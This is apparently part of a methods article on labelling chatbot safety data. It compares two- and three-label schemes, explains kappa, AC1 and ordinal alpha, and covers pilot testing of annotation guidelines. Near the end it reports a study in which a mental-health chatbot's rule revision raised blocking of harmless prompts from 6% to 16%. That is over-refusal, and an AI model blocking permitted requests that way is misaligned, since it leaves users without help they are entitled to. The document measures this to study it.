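The researchers built a simple statistical model of each rater's labels to find out what influences them. For BeaverTails, the model records which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in a text and estimates which of them make the rater more likely to choose "unsafe". To test the method, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered both rules.

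Oesterling and colleagues then applied a version of it to the human raters in DICES. Some raters had called a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers count both as policy ambiguity, because the policy didn't say how to treat such replies. They also found differences between groups. When a user claimed the Earth was flat and the chatbot responded kindly, then changed the subject, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

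Of these sources, a better label scheme can most directly reduce policy ambiguity, for example with a rule on replies that change the subject. It can also prevent some operational failures. For example, raters who label the prompt and the reply separately are less likely to condemn a harmless reply because of what the user wrote. With value pluralism, a stricter rule can make raters with different values choose the same label, but they will still disagree about what the label should be.

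The flat-Earth reply shows how hard it can be to tell ambiguity from pluralism. A rule on changing the subject would settle the reply's label, but whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the millennials or the older raters are right. Someone still has to make that choice when models assign the labels. Models differ because of how developers trained them, so a vote among five models doesn't represent five groups of people.

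### Why agreement among models can mislead

In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether chatbot responses were safe. GPT-5 and Claude Opus checked a sample of these labels and agreed with 91% and 92% of them, respectively. Three people also judged 76 responses that GPT-4o had labelled unsafe and 76 that it had labelled safe. The paper reports that on average they judged 11.33% of the "unsafe" responses to be safe (its counts give 11.8%), but fewer than 2% of the "safe" ones to be unsafe.

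Across both halves, the people agreed with GPT-4o about 93% of the time, slightly more often than the other models did. But 27 of their 31 corrections changed "unsafe" to "safe". A guard model trained on such labels would tend to flag too much, and the overall agreement rate doesn't show this. The size of the error is uncertain, because the three people changed 5, 7 and 15 of the 76 "unsafe" labels. They had also co-written the paper, and the system they had built scores better when more responses count as safe.

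Other models may not catch such errors because they make the same ones. Models learn from much of the same text, and developers tune them in similar ways. In the media bias study, ratings by GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, while correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Li, Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap for toxicity. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the average scores was 0.963 for the models and 0.953 for the students. Two averages that reliable should correlate at about 0.96 if they measure the same thing, but these correlated at only 0.862.

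Shared errors also limit what voting can achieve. Philipp and colleagues tried every combination of three, five or seven of their stronger models, and none beat the 87.8% agreement with physicians that Gemini 3 Flash achieved alone. In the five-model combination with the highest kappa, the individual models agreed with the physicians on 81 to 88% of answers. A majority vote would have agreed with them about 96% of the time if the models' errors were independent. Shared training may not be the only cause of the shared errors, since some questions are hard for any rater and the physicians' consensus may contain mistakes.

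There is more direct evidence that models from the same family share errors. Four of the five models that had also answered the medical questions rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In most comparisons between different models from the same family, the rater also favoured the other model's answers. These ratings concerned medical correctness, but a similar bias could have affected Qwen3Guard's safety labels, because Qwen Team used Qwen models both to write some of its training responses and to label them.

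Shared errors are probably most harmful on borderline items. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human annotators on four datasets. Disagreement among the annotators was the best predictor of whether a model matched them, and models did worst on the items that divided people.

Suppose ten people would split five to five on the novelist's prompt, but three models have all learned to associate questions about poison with harm. All three models label the prompt "unsafe", so a contested prompt enters the dataset as a clear case. A team that finds borderline items by looking for disagreement between models, as Qwen Team did to create its "controversial" label, would miss this one. People therefore need to check a sample of the items on which all the models agree, as well as those on which they disagree.

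## Measuring agreement when the number of labels changes

Adding a borderline label changes both how often raters agree and how the usual statistics measure that agreement. If a team adds "Needs Caution" and its kappa drops, either change could be the cause. A simple model of a rater helps to separate the two.

### Noise and cut points

Suppose every item has a true severity, a number that is higher for more dangerous items. A rater perceives this number plus a random error from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With two labels, there is one cut point at 0, and the rater labels an item "unsafe" if its perceived severity is above it. With three labels, the cut points are −0.5 and 0.5, and the rater labels an item "borderline" if its perceived severity falls between them.

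Suppose the novelist's prompt is at 0. With two labels, each rater is equally likely to choose either one, so two raters agree half the time. With three labels, agreement depends on the size of the raters' errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each rater chooses "borderline" 38% of the time and each of the other labels 31% of the time, so two raters agree about 34% of the time (0.38² + 0.31² + 0.31²). If the standard deviation is 0.25, each rater chooses "borderline" 95% of the time, and two raters agree 91% of the time.

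| True severity | Standard deviation of the noise | Agreement with two labels | Agreement with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 39% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 96% | 50% |

For an item exactly midway between two labels, adding a third label for the middle raises agreement only if each rater chooses it more than two thirds of the time. That requires the middle band to be nearly twice as wide as the standard deviation of the raters' noise. If raters are noisier than that, adding the label lowers agreement.

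Even when raters are careful, adding a borderline label lowers their agreement on items near the edges of its band. An item at 0.5 was easy to label "unsafe" with two labels, but it now lies on the boundary between "borderline" and "unsafe". With two disputed boundaries instead of one, overall agreement falls from 93% to 86% if items are spread evenly from −2 to 2 and the noise is 0.25. A borderline label therefore raises overall agreement only when many items are near the middle of its band. That could be true of a dataset like the one by Ferrao and colleagues, who deliberately collected hard prompts, but it is less likely in a random sample of chatbot prompts.

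Lower agreement can still be worth accepting, because with two labels the choice for the novelist's prompt is essentially random and the data doesn't show that. The model also covers only borderline items that are moderately harmful. A prompt that is borderline because earlier messages are missing has no single position on the line.

### Raters with different thresholds

So far both raters have had the same cut points. Suppose instead that they have two labels and little noise (0.25), but one rater cuts at 0 and the other at 0.5. They agree on an item at 0.25 only 27% of the time, compared with 50% if each chose a label by tossing a coin.

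Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, seem to have met this problem. Two radiologists independently labelled 865 answer options from radiology questions, using the same written rules. One marked 33% of the options as high-risk and the other marked 69%. They agreed on 59.8% of the options, with a kappa of 0.29. The stricter radiologist flagged 269 of the 289 options that the other flagged, compared with about 200 expected by chance. Wind and colleagues conclude that the two mostly agreed on the clearest risks and differed in how far they extended the label. When they judged whether options contradicted the evidence, the radiologist who had flagged more risks flagged only 4% of the options and the other flagged 40%, although both later confirmed that they had understood the rule the same way.

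The direction of disagreements often shows whether they come from noise or from different thresholds, which kappa alone doesn't show. Tran, Dolgun and Demirhan (2021), in *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures*, discuss two radiologists who sorted 85 breast films into four categories. The first labeled nine films "suspected cancer" that the second labeled "benign disease", while the reverse happened only once. Noise alone would tend to give similar numbers in both directions. Kappa was 0.47, and it would have been 0.61 if both had called those nine films benign. A sharper definition or a calibration session might bring two thresholds together, but it would do less for raters who find the items hard to read.

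### The same labels, several kappas

The next complication is the statistic itself. Suppose two raters label 100 items as follows:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: borderline | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| Rater A: borderline | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 68 items. Given how often they use each label, they would agree on 44% of items by chance (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). Kappa is therefore (0.68 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 0.43.

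That calculation penalises a split between "safe" and "borderline" as much as a split between "safe" and "unsafe". Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two annotators choose neighbouring labels. With linear weights on three labels, they get half credit. Observed agreement becomes 82%, chance agreement becomes 60%, and kappa rises to 0.55.

The team could also merge the labels. Here are the results under each mapping:

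| | Three labels | Permissive (borderline counts as safe) | Strict (borderline counts as unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 68% | 84% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 44% | 68% | 52% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The raters agree more often under the permissive mapping, but kappa is higher under the strict one. This is because 80% of the labels are "safe" under the permissive mapping, so the expected chance agreement in the kappa formula is high.

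The linearly weighted kappa of 0.55 lies between the two merged values, as it always will, because it is a weighted average of the kappas obtained by splitting the scale at each boundary (Warrens, 2011, *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*). Each is weighted by 1 minus its chance agreement, so here the calculation is (0.32 × 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.583) / 0.80. A team that blocks borderline items cares mainly about the boundary between "safe" and "borderline", so the strict kappa is more useful to it than an average over both boundaries.

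Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that in any non-trivial table with at least three categories, some merger raises kappa and another lowers it. In this table, merging "safe" and "unsafe" and keeping "borderline" separate lowers kappa to 0.125. No team would train on that mapping, but its kappa measures whether the raters agree on which items are borderline, and they hardly do. When one rater chose "borderline", the other did so only 30% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Agreement on a middle label can be much higher. In JudiBench, even "warn", the least reliable label, had a match rate of 67%.

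The choice of mapping can also change which rater looks best. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* compares three models with an expert consensus after reducing the models' five-point scores to three categories. When scores of 1 and 2 formed the lowest category and 4 and 5 the highest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher weighted kappa than Gemini 3 Pro (0.191 against 0.152). Gemini had the higher kappa under two other groupings of the same scores (0.496 against 0.450, and 0.373 against 0.292).

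### Why merging doesn't simulate a two-label scheme

If the raters had been given only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", their kappa might have been different from the 0.58 calculated after merging. In the noise model, raters with only two labels would put the cut at 0, whereas the strict mapping puts it at −0.5 and the permissive mapping puts it at 0.5.

The three-label data in the worked table are consistent with a wide range of two-label kappas. At least one rater chose "borderline" for 34 of the 100 items. Suppose that with two labels the raters would have kept all their "safe" and "unsafe" answers and changed each "borderline" to one or the other. Kappa would have been 0.50 if they had tossed a coin each time, about 0.90 if they had always chosen the same label where possible, and about 0.11 if they had always chosen opposite labels.

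Merging can overstate agreement, most clearly on the six items that both raters called borderline. Either mapping counts all six as agreement, but two people who both find the novelist's prompt doubtful could easily disagree about it when they have to choose.

Even the "safe" and "unsafe" answers might change, since a shorter list of labels can make raters think about an item differently. To find out, a team has to give the same items to two separate groups of raters, one with three labels and one with two. It can then apply its mapping to the three-label group's answers and compare the resulting decisions with the two-label group's.

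### The effect of prevalence

Kappa also depends on how common unsafe items are. Suppose two raters each mislabel a random 10% of items, whether those items are safe or unsafe. They agree 82% of the time whatever the mix, because they agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%). The other measures change a great deal:

| Items that are truly unsafe | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | When one rater says "unsafe", the other does too |
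|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 36% |

The same pattern can occur in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who gave the same answer for 53 of 60 eyes, "yes" for 52 and "no" for one. Kappa was 0.18. When the paper rebalanced the agreements to 27 and 26 and kept the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

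If one rater gives every item the same label, kappa is 0 no matter how often the other rater agrees. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a project that tracks AI harms through social media comments. Its annotators were checking outputs that were nearly all correct, so their labels varied little.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if raters had assigned every one at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve when the items are nearly all alike. For safety work, the last column of the table above supports Kraemer's side. When only 5% of items are unsafe, most of a rater's "unsafe" labels are mistakenly applied to safe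 items, and the other rater rarely makes the same mistakes. This matters to a team that wants to know whether it can trust an "unsafe" label, but the 82% agreement doesn't show it.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If p is the share of all labels that fall in a given category, and there are q categories, then

chance agreement in AC1 = sum of p × (1 − p) over the categories / (q − 1)

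AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls when one label dominates, whereas kappa's rises. AC1 therefore avoids kappa's collapse, but it isn't neutral either. In the table, it went up as unsafe items became rare, although the raters were no better.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested these measures on a task with known answers. More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest. The researchers assembled the participants' answers into 384 sessions, varying the number of categories, the difficulty and how often the same answer was correct. Because they knew the right answers, they could estimate how much of the agreement came from guessing. When the correct answers went from balanced to 99% the same, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, although true reliability stayed at about 0.55.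 AC1 came closest to the true values overall. Plain percentage agreement, which most textbooks warn against, best predicted which sessions were more reliable, but it overstated reliability by 13 points on average.

AC1 exaggerated the effect of adding categories, rising from 0.47 with two categories to 0.66 with eight, while true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. Judging bars is also much simpler than judging prompts, where two raters can share a misunderstanding of a policy. They will then agree without guessing, and no measure of agreement will reveal their mistake.

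### SalamahBench

These problems all bear on one of the few safety datasets that report agreement for both two and three labels. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, tested how Arabic language models respond to harmful prompts. Two experts independently judged 1,440 responses, with these results before a third person settled the disagreements:

| What the experts judged | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
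|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two labels | 85.83% | 0.714 | 0.721 |
| Safety, three labels | 78.12% | 0.598 | 0.701 |
| Whether the response was a refusal | 90.83% | 0.669 | 0.873 |
| Variety of Arabic, six labels | 98.12% | 0.419 | 0.981 |

Kappa fell substantially when the third safety label was added, but AC1 hardly fell. The two measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Calculations from the published figures show that kappa's estimate fell only from about 50% with two labels to 46% with three, while AC1's fell from 49% to 27%, which almost cancelled out the drop in observed agreement. Given what Zhao and colleagues found about AC1 and the number of categories, its stability here is weak evidence that the third label did no harm.

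The drop in kappa isn't good evidence of harm either. Abdelnasser and colleagues give the two-label figures in their appendix without explaining how they derived them. They describe only one safety question, so they probably merged the three labels into two afterwards. In that case, both sets of figures come from the same judgements, and merging turned 111 of the 315 disagreements into agreements. Merging can't turn an agreement into a disagreement, so raw agreement had to be at least as high with two labels. We can't learn from this comparison what the experts would have done with a two-label form.

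The other rows show the effect of prevalence. The experts agreed more often about refusals than about safety, but their kappa for refusals was lower. They agreed almost perfectly on the variety of Arabic, yet kappa was only 0.419 because 98% of the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic.

The safety kappas might also have been lower on ordinary responses. To get enough unsafe examples, the researchers aimed for a sample in which a guard model had flagged about half of the responses, and 42% of the sample was unsafe. Across the whole benchmark, Qwen3Guard flagged only 4 to 20% of each main model's responses, even counting those it labeled controversial.

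Kappa can be higher with more labels, even when raw agreement is lower. In a separate check of 500 prompts, two experts judged whether each prompt was harmful and, if so, whether its existing harm category was correct. They agreed on harmfulness 94.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.820. On the final label, which had twelve possible values, they agreed 91.0% of the time, but kappa was 0.888 because chance agreement is much lower when labels are spread over twelve categories. The experts also saw the same proposed category and only had to accept or reject it, which made agreement easier than if they had chosen from a list. Abdelnasser and colleagues advise caution when comparing kappa for two labels with kappa for many.

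### When to use weights or ordinal alpha

Weighted measures suit labels that have a real order, such as severity levels, but not harm types, which have none. "Borderline" fits the order when it means moderate harm. If it means "I need more context" or "I don't know this subject", it doesn't lie between "safe" and "unsafe", so giving half credit for it makes little sense.

The choice of weights also affects kappa. Quadratic weights penalise each disagreement by the square of the distance between the labels, so on a three-label scale, labels one step apart get three quarters of the credit for an exact match. In the worked table, quadratic weights raise kappa from 0.55 to 0.66 for the same labels. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* finds no agreed rule for choosing weights but considers linear weights easier to interpret.

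Weighting can hide disagreement at a boundary that matters. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored how easily people could access and deploy various models. They disagreed only between levels 2 and 3, and the quadratically weighted kappa was 0.912. That score is reassuring if nothing depends on this boundary, but if a safety policy blocked everything from level 3 up, every one of those disagreements would change a decision, just as confusing "conceptual" with "detailed" replies does in BioDisclose.

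Weighted agreement measures can become less accurate as the number of categories grows if raters apply different thresholds. In simulations by Tran and colleagues, this happened when one rater tended to favour one of two neighbouring categories, though the effect was small when raters otherwise agreed well. AC2, the weighted version of AC1, was among the more dependable measures with quadratic weights.

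Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient than kappa when a project has many raters and each of them sees only some of the items. It is calculated as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The ordinal version calculates the distance between two labels by adding half the number of times raters used each one to the full count of any labels between them, then squaring the sum. The worked table contains 200 labels: 120 "safe", 40 "borderline" and 40 "unsafe". Before squaring, the distance from "safe" to "borderline" is 60 + 20, or 80, and the distance from "borderline" to "unsafe" is 20 + 20, or 40. After squaring, a disagreement between "safe" and "borderline" counts four times as much as one between "borderline" and "unsafe". Ordinal alpha for the table is 0.65.

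Most safety datasets contain mostly safe items, so this imbalance will be common. It may be the opposite of what a team wants if the most harmful error is confusing a borderline reply with a dangerous one. Ordinal alpha is also sensitive to prevalence, as kappa is. It is a reasonable summary for a severity scale with several raters per item, but a team with a fixed blocking threshold should also report agreement on either side of that threshold.

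### Which figures to publish

No single coefficient lets a reader compare a two-label dataset with a three-label one. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa values can't be reliably compared across studies. The guide to ordinal data recommends reporting at least one plain measure of agreement and one chance-corrected measure, both with confidence intervals, and how often each label occurs.

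For safety labels, the most useful addition is the full table of how often two raters gave each combination of labels to the same item. The table has nine cells for a three-label scheme, and readers can use it to calculate any of the measures above, try both mappings and see whether one rater was consistently stricter. With more than two raters, the team can publish the individual votes instead.

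The match rate for each label is also easy to understand. In the worked table it is 83% for "safe", 60% for "unsafe" and 30% for "borderline", which identifies the weak label much more directly than a kappa of 0.43 does. If the team merges labels before training, it should also report agreement on the merged labels and state that raters chose from more labels than the classifier uses. It should also describe how it selected the items, because enriching the sample with unsafe items can raise kappa considerably.

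Confidence intervals matter most when a team compares label schemes. With 100 items, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.43 runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.59. If two groups of raters labeled separate sets of 100 items, and one scored 0.43 with three labels while the other scored 0.58 with two, the difference could easily be due to chance.

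## Testing a label scheme before full collection

Comparing label schemes takes many more labels than a casual trial provides, so a team should plan the comparison before paying for full collection. Survey researchers have always believed in testing questions first, but for decades they did it badly. Schaeffer and Presser (2003) write in *The Science of Asking Questions* that a pretest used to mean unstructured feedback from a few interviewers about a handful of interviews, and that almost nobody studied whether this helped. They describe better methods, most of which should also work for safety labels.

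### Writing down what each label is for

Before recruiting annotators, the team should write beside each label what will happen to an item that gets it. For prompts like the novelist's, "safe" might mean that the chatbot answers, "needs context" that it asks a question, and "unsafe" that it refuses. This makes it easy to spot labels that don't affect any decision.

Raters should see these decisions too. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) recommends telling raters what the data is for and whether a system will use it to punish people. It cites a survey in which over two thirds of crowdworkers thought that knowing a task's purpose would help them.

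Telling annotators the purpose of a task isn't enough to make the features they report match direct judgments of a rule. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, some participants who only reported features also learned why the features mattered, for example that the aim was to judge whether school meals were "healthy and wholesome". Their answers still implied significantly different violations from those of participants who judged the rule directly. For meals and pets, the added context made no significant difference on average. The participants who judged the rule gave their verdict first and then ticked the features that justified it, and a safety annotation form can use the same order.

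### Thinking aloud on hard items

In a think-aloud test, a rater reads an item aloud and describes their reasoning while choosing a label. *Think-aloud interviews* (2019), a guide to studying how students reason about statistics, allows ten minutes for instructions, thirty for the questions and twenty to review the answers. The interviewer doesn't interrupt during the questions, because the aim is to learn how people reason on their own. The method also works for annotation. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), ten people thought aloud while labelling conversations with two different tools, then discussed both in an interview.

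The test items should be hard to label, because such interviews reveal little when people answer automatically, as *EmpathiSEr* (2025) notes after testing a questionnaire on six software practitioners. A rater who sees a pancake recipe, for example, will label it safe and have nothing to report. A test with six people can find confusing wording but is too small to show how common the confusion is.

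Schaeffer and Presser warn that people often know what they decided but not how, and that thinking aloud can change how they do the task. Interviewers therefore rely mainly on questions they ask after each answer. For the novelist's prompt, they could ask which rule the rater applied and what the rater took "operational detail" to mean. If one rater thinks the phrase covers the name of a laboratory test and another thinks it covers only doses and methods, the team has found a fault in the definition, whereas a vote count would show only that the two disagreed.

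Some researchers use these interviews only to record how people interpret a question. Others also use them to bring people's interpretation closer to the intended meaning, as *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026) does. A team with a fixed policy needs to do this too, by rewording its definitions and trying them on new raters.

Clear wording matters even more if language models will assign the labels. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) points out that a model can't ask what a guideline means, as a person can, so any ambiguity directly affects the labels. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), models performed substantially better on every dataset with the full guidelines than with minimal instructions.

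### The split-ballot test

In a split-ballot test, the team randomly assigns raters to different schemes and gives every group the same items, as Kern and colleagues did with their five layouts. Random assignment matters because raters differ. If experienced staff used the old scheme and new recruits used the new one, the team couldn't tell whether differences in the labels came from the scheme or the staff.

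The versions of a label scheme being tested should differ in only one respect. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the opinion group and the guidelines group differed in how their questions were worded as well as in whether they got detailed guidelines. Wording alone can be ruled out as the cause of the guidelines group's higher agreement only because a third group got the policy-style question without the detailed guidelines.

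The team should compare the time per item, accuracy on a subset that experts have labelled carefully, and the share of unsafe labels under both the strict and the permissive mapping. Without the expert labels, the team can't tell whether a higher unsafe share means that annotators using the new scheme catch more harmful prompts or label more harmless ones unsafe.

Model raters make a split-ballot test much cheaper, because one model can label every item under both schemes without the first set of labels affecting the second. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) runs each form three times to check whether a model repeats its labels, then compares the most common label from those runs across forms. A model can repeat its labels on the same form and still change them when the form changes, so rerunning the same prompt doesn't replace a split-ballot test.

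### How many labels the test needs

Suppose 30% of labels are "unsafe" under the current scheme, and the team wants to know whether a new one raises this to 35%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the schemes don't differ, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The second figure is the test's power. If every label were independent, each group would need

labels per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05²

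or about 1,370. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The middle term measures how much the labels vary, and 0.05 is the difference to detect.

Labels from the same rater aren't independent, however, because a strict rater tends to be strict about everything. The intraclass correlation measures this tendency. Li, Zhao and colleagues used it to see whether students and models gave an item the same score, but here it compares one rater's labels on different items. At 0, a rater's labels are no more alike than labels from different raters. At 1, each rater gives every item the same label, so fifty labels from one rater are no more informative than one.

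The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the number of labels needed:

design effect = 1 + (labels per rater − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 50 labels per rater and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Each group then needs about 4,730 labels from 95 raters.

Even that may be too few. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, modelled safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations by 252 people and separated differences between raters from differences between conversations. Their figures imply an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.17 for a label that applies to 30% of items. Raters with detailed guidelines would probably be more alike, since these people came from deliberately varied backgrounds and judged conversations designed to provoke the chatbot. The table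 shows how much the value matters:

| Intraclass correlation | Labels per rater | Design effect | Labels per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 1.45 | 1,990 | 199 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 3.45 | 4,730 | 95 |
| 0.17 | 10 | 2.53 | 3,470 | 347 |
| 0.17 | 50 | 9.33 | 12,780 | 256 |

A team can estimate its own value from a small first batch. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) does this kind of analysis with a model that has separate terms for the conversation, the rater and the remaining noise.

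Collecting more labels from each rater can't make up for having few raters. At an intraclass correlation of 0.05, each group needs at least 69 people, however many items they label. A project with twelve raters, like *AEGIS2.0*, would have six per group and could at best reliably detect an increase from 30% to about 47%. It could instead have every rater use both schemes, each on a different half of the items, with half the raters starting on each scheme. Each rater's strictness would then affect both schemes about equally. However, raters who have just used a "borderline" label may think differently about the other two labels when they switch to the scheme without it.

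The number of items also matters, because if the groups label only 50 hand-picked prompts, even thousands of labels will provide little information about other prompts. With five labels per item, 4,730 labels cover 946 items.

### Signs of trouble

The pilot also shows how raters use the borderline category. A high borderline rate might mean that many items really are ambiguous, or that raters are satisficing. These patterns help to tell the two apart:

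| Sign | Satisficing is likelier if | Real ambiguity is likelier if | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The borderline rate varies widely between raters | Raters with high rates scatter the label over different items | They choose the same items as each other | Retrain careless raters, or define the edges of the category with examples |
| The rate rises through a session | It rises even when each rater sees the items in random order, and falls after a break | It rises only when harder items come later | Shorten sessions, or shuffle the items and clarify the rules for the hard ones |
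| Borderline labels go with fast answers | A rater gives them faster than their other labels, on all kinds of items | The fast ones all concern a gap in the policy that the rater already knows | Require a reason for every label, or fill the gap |
| Raters mark clear control items borderline | A few raters do so on many different controls | Many raters do so on the same control | Retrain those raters, or correct the rule or the control |
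| One harm type supplies most borderline labels | Raters settle the items when they have more time | Experts with plenty of time also find them borderline | Simplify that part of the policy, or add a rule or more context |

Some variation between raters is due to chance. If raters label 10% of items borderline overall and each sees 50 randomly chosen items, most will have rates between 2% and 18% even if they all apply the same standard. When a rater falls outside that range, it helps to look at which items they labeled borderline. If a rater with a higher rate marks nearly everything that the others mark, as the stricter radiologist did in the study by Wind and colleagues, a different threshold is a more likely explanation than carelessness.

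Control items are items whose labels the team assumes no reasonable person would dispute. A pancake recipe would qualify, and so would a request for help poisoning a named neighbour without being caught. The novelist's prompt would not qualify, because reasonable people could disagree about how to label it.

When these signs conflict, the team can give raters some of the same items again after a delay. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people rated ambiguous images a second time after five months. Their first and second ratings correlated at 0.788, while ratings by different people correlated at 0.673 across the dataset. Part of the disagreement between people therefore came from stable differences in how they saw the images. Few papers in language research report a retest. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec,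 2026) cites a count of 56 out of more than 80,000. But a rater who habitually presses "borderline" will also look consistent in a retest, so the team still needs control items.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems, each with its own remedy. A rater may ignore the instructions, the instructions may be incomplete, the item may lack information, the answer may depend on personal values, or the task may have the wrong kind of rater, such as a model standing in for human preferences. They recommend an option for marking items that nobody could label, which separates missing information from incomplete instructions.

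*Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates causes in another way, by letting each rater give a range of answers. On a five-level severity scale, a rater who marks levels 2 to 4 for a reply finds it ambiguous. If one rater marks only level 2 and another only level 4, each has a clear view and they disagree. More context might help with the ambiguity but is less likely to help with the disagreement.

Teams should be careful about removing raters because of these signs. Homan and colleagues removed 31 people, but only after checking each suspicious rater's answers by hand. Fleisig and colleagues advise against using disagreement as a filter, because it can remove people with minority views along with careless ones. They prefer to check whether each rater's own answers are consistent. Harvey and colleagues mention a study of managers who responded to low agreement by refusing to pay large numbers of annotators,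 even though unclear tasks were probably to blame.

### Tighter rules or recorded differences

When the pilot shows real disagreement, a team can write tighter guidelines or keep the differing labels as data. Röttger and colleagues call these the prescriptive and descriptive approaches and argue that a team should choose one deliberately, based on how it will use the data.

A guard model that enforces one company's policy needs prescriptive labels. Written guidelines also let outsiders see which view the labels encode and object to it. But writing rules for unforeseen cases and training people to apply them takes work. Facebook's content guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Even with detailed rules and training, some personal judgement remains.

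Descriptive labels suit a team that wants to know how different people see a reply, or how many users would find a refusal reasonable. In one conversation from Homan and colleagues, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A team that wrote a rule for such replies without this data might never learn that the groups saw them so differently.

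Descriptive data needs many raters per item, chosen to represent the people whose views matter. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected toxicity labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts. Unusual opinions are also hard to distinguish from mistakes, and a collection of different opinions won't give a developer a classifier that behaves in one specified way.

Röttger and colleagues' experiment shows that detailed guidelines can make raters agree, but not that the labels they agree on are right. Fleisig and colleagues point out that many projects mix the two approaches, so these projects should state which disagreements they accept. For example, raters could reasonably label a picture of a painted bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Similarly, a safety team might let raters differ on whether a joke about poison is in bad taste but require them all to mark instructions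 for using poison as unsafe.

A team can also use the two approaches in sequence. It could collect opinions from a varied group during the pilot, use them to find the items on which people's values differ, and then write rules for the full collection, knowing whose opinions each rule overrides.

### Revising the scheme and measuring the cost

Revising a label scheme can have larger side effects than the team expects. In Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, two trainee clinical psychologists helped write safety rules for mental-health chatbots. They first rated 19 items independently, choosing the same severity level for 13 and differing by one level on the other six. Four questions about the rules came up during the rating, and one of the clinicians settled them in writing.

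The researchers then ran the system before and after the revision on 500 prompts designed to reveal over-refusal. The share of replies it blocked rose from 6% to 16%. Most guard models had judged these prompts harmless, so many of the 50 additional blocks were probably mistakes. The new rules accounted for a net six of them. The rest came from rewording the questions that a language model answered about each conversation before the rules applied, so testing only the rules would have missed most of the increase.

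Their pilot also shows that a perfect agreement score can be weak evidence that a label is reliable. The two clinicians had a kappa of 1.0 on whether replies gave improper medication advice, but only one of the 19 items was positive.

Teams often revise their guidelines until agreement passes a target, then end the pilot. *Modeling Multi-Dimensional Cognitive States in Large Language Models under Cognitive Crowding* (2026) trained annotators on 50 items and refined its guidelines until kappa exceeded 0.75. Repeated testing makes that target easier to pass by luck. With two equally common labels and a true kappa of 0.65, two raters have about a one in five chance of passing on any 50 items, and a better than even chance of passing at least once in four attempts. If the attempts reuse the same items, raters may remember what the group decided. It is safer to set aside a larger batch that nobody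 has discussed and test agreement on it once, after the last revision.

### Freezing and documenting the scheme

The team should stop changing the form once full collection starts, because labels from different versions may not be comparable. If a serious gap appears, the team can issue a new version, record which version produced each label, and relabel a sample of earlier items to measure how much the labels shifted.

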